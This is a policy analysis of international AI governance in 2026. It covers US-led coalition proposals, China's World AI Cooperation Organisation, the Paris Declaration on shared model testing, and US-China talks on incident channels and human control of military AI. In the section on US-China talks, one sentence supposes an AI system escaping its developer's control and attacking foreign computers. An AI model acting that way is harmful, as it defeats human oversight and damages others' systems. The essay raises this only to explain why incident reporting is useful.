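Leading developers want the United States to write the rules with its allies. At the G7 lunch on 17 June, five days after the order, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to write them. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada was in favour but the meeting produced nothing binding. In September, OpenAI separately proposed US-led international standards.

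Developers have commercial reasons to want this. They would rather meet one set of requirements than several, and an alliance might protect their foreign customers from another sudden ban. Their proposals are therefore better evidence of what suits American companies than of which country others would follow.

Canada supported an American-led coalition in the same week that Carney called for more diverse suppliers. These aims are compatible, because a country that fears American decisions can try to influence them while it looks for a second supplier. In November Canada also signed the Paris Declaration. A government with some doubts about every sponsor can join several initiatives, as long as each one requires little of its members.

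### China's cooperation organisation

China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai in July 2025 but did not secure formal approval. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including ten from Africa and twelve from Asia, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania also signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026).

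*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the World AI Cooperation Organisation as independent and following the purposes of the UN Charter, but its headquarters are in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping told potential members that AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts China's offer of open-source technology and inclusive development with American export controls.

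The American cut-off could have persuaded some countries that China was the more dependable sponsor. The proposal stalled in 2025 and succeeded five weeks after the June order, which is consistent with this. But governments usually need longer than five weeks to negotiate and approve a founding agreement, so many of the 29 had probably decided before the order. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran were also at odds with Washington for reasons unrelated to AI, and would probably have signed anyway.

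Members on reasonable terms with both powers are better evidence. Vietnam signed despite a long territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea, so trust in Chinese intentions is unlikely to have been the reason. Brazil had been a guest at the G7 summit a month before it became a founder, and neither country had to choose between the two powers to join.

Access to Chinese models cannot explain much either, because companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their weights for both members and non-members. Access to things China can withhold, such as investment, training and computing power, is a stronger explanation. Many developing countries also trade heavily with China and use Chinese telecoms equipment. To test whether this dependence matters, researchers could compare the list of signatories with Christie and colleagues' scores for Huawei, after allowing for each country's relations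 with Washington.

The organisation may appeal to developing countries simply because it offers them membership. Kenya is the only African member of the international testing network, and Sierra Leone is the only African signatory of the Paris Declaration. A government with no AI laboratory and no place at the G7 can become a founding member in Shanghai without believing that China tests models well. Joining is also a much smaller step than adopting Chinese tests, which include questions about challenges to China's political system.

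American critics see the organisation as a bid for influence. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), a commentary in the Washington Examiner, argues that the Trump administration has begun to make developing countries a better offer. Its example is a statement on emerging technologies that G20 innovation ministers agreed on 2 September. China's representatives also joined the statement, so it hardly forced anyone to choose between the two powers.

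### The Paris Declaration

France's initiative comes closest to a programme for shared testing. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They would publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. Developers also promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, including during training. The declaration mentions the international testing network as a way to make results easier to compare.

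The Dutch list of signatories includes nine governments and nine companies. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, counted six governments and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. The declaration was still open to new signatories, so some governments may have joined after the first announcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

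Of the EU's 27 member states, only Finland, France and the Netherlands signed. Four of the testing network's ten members did: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian, but neither country's government signed. If confidence in European leadership were the main reason to join, more of France's closest partners should have done so.

French diplomacy explains fairly well which companies signed. Seven of the nine, all but Microsoft and Hugging Face, had executives on the guest list for the G7 lunch that France hosted in June. Google DeepMind was also on the list, but Google did not sign.

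Each of the three explanations has something in its favour:

- **Trust.** France does not control the leading models and cannot cut anyone off from them, so smaller countries have less to fear from its leadership. OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to promise foreign governments information about dangerous abilities and incidents.
- **Need for a market.** American companies want to keep selling in Europe and may have signed to earn goodwill. But the AI Act binds them whether or not they sign, and Google and Meta sell there too.
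- **Dependence.** The governments depend on American models, not French ones. This gives them a reason to cooperate with one another and to bring American developers into the arrangement.

Dependence seems the strongest of these explanations for the governments, because it fits both their complaints in June and their wish to include OpenAI and Anthropic. It also explains the declaration's cautious wording, under which developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore keep giving the US government the first look at a new model and still honour the declaration.

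The two companies signed both the American accord and the French declaration. The texts are broadly similar, and both call for independent evaluation and better control of models that act in unintended ways, so the companies did not have to decide which government they trusted more. Google, Meta and xAI signed only the American accord. This is consistent with the US government's greater power over them, but they may also have objected to something in the French text.

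At the G7 summit Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited aviation as an example of trusted cooperation between the EU and the United States. "We test planes before flying them," she said, according to *Trump's AI Kill Switch Rankles G7 Summit*. Each aviation regulator can refuse an aircraft it has not approved and demand the evidence it needs from the manufacturer. But the Paris signatories have no comparable agreement with the United States, and the declaration gives them no new power to demand a model for testing.

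### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China stayed out of each other's initiatives but did talk to each other. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*.

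The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

A channel for reporting AI incidents requires very little trust. If an AI system escapes its developer's control and starts attacking foreign computers, both governments want it known that the attack was an accident. The government that receives the warning can check its networks and ignore the message if nothing is wrong. Mayer and colleagues' account of cooperation without trust fits this case, because each side can rely on the other's self-interest.

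The military promise is different because neither country can easily inspect the other's weapons to see whether a person makes the final decision, and a country that relied on a false promise could lose a war. Both leaders can also make the promise at little risk, since the other side would struggle to catch them breaking it. Without some form of inspection, neither country has much reason to change its own weapons because of what the other said.

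Neither the United States nor China has announced that it will accept the other's safety tests. Chinese testers have less access to the leading American models than CAISI has to Chinese ones. A shared test would require either the United States to give up that advantage or China to accept results it could not fully repeat.
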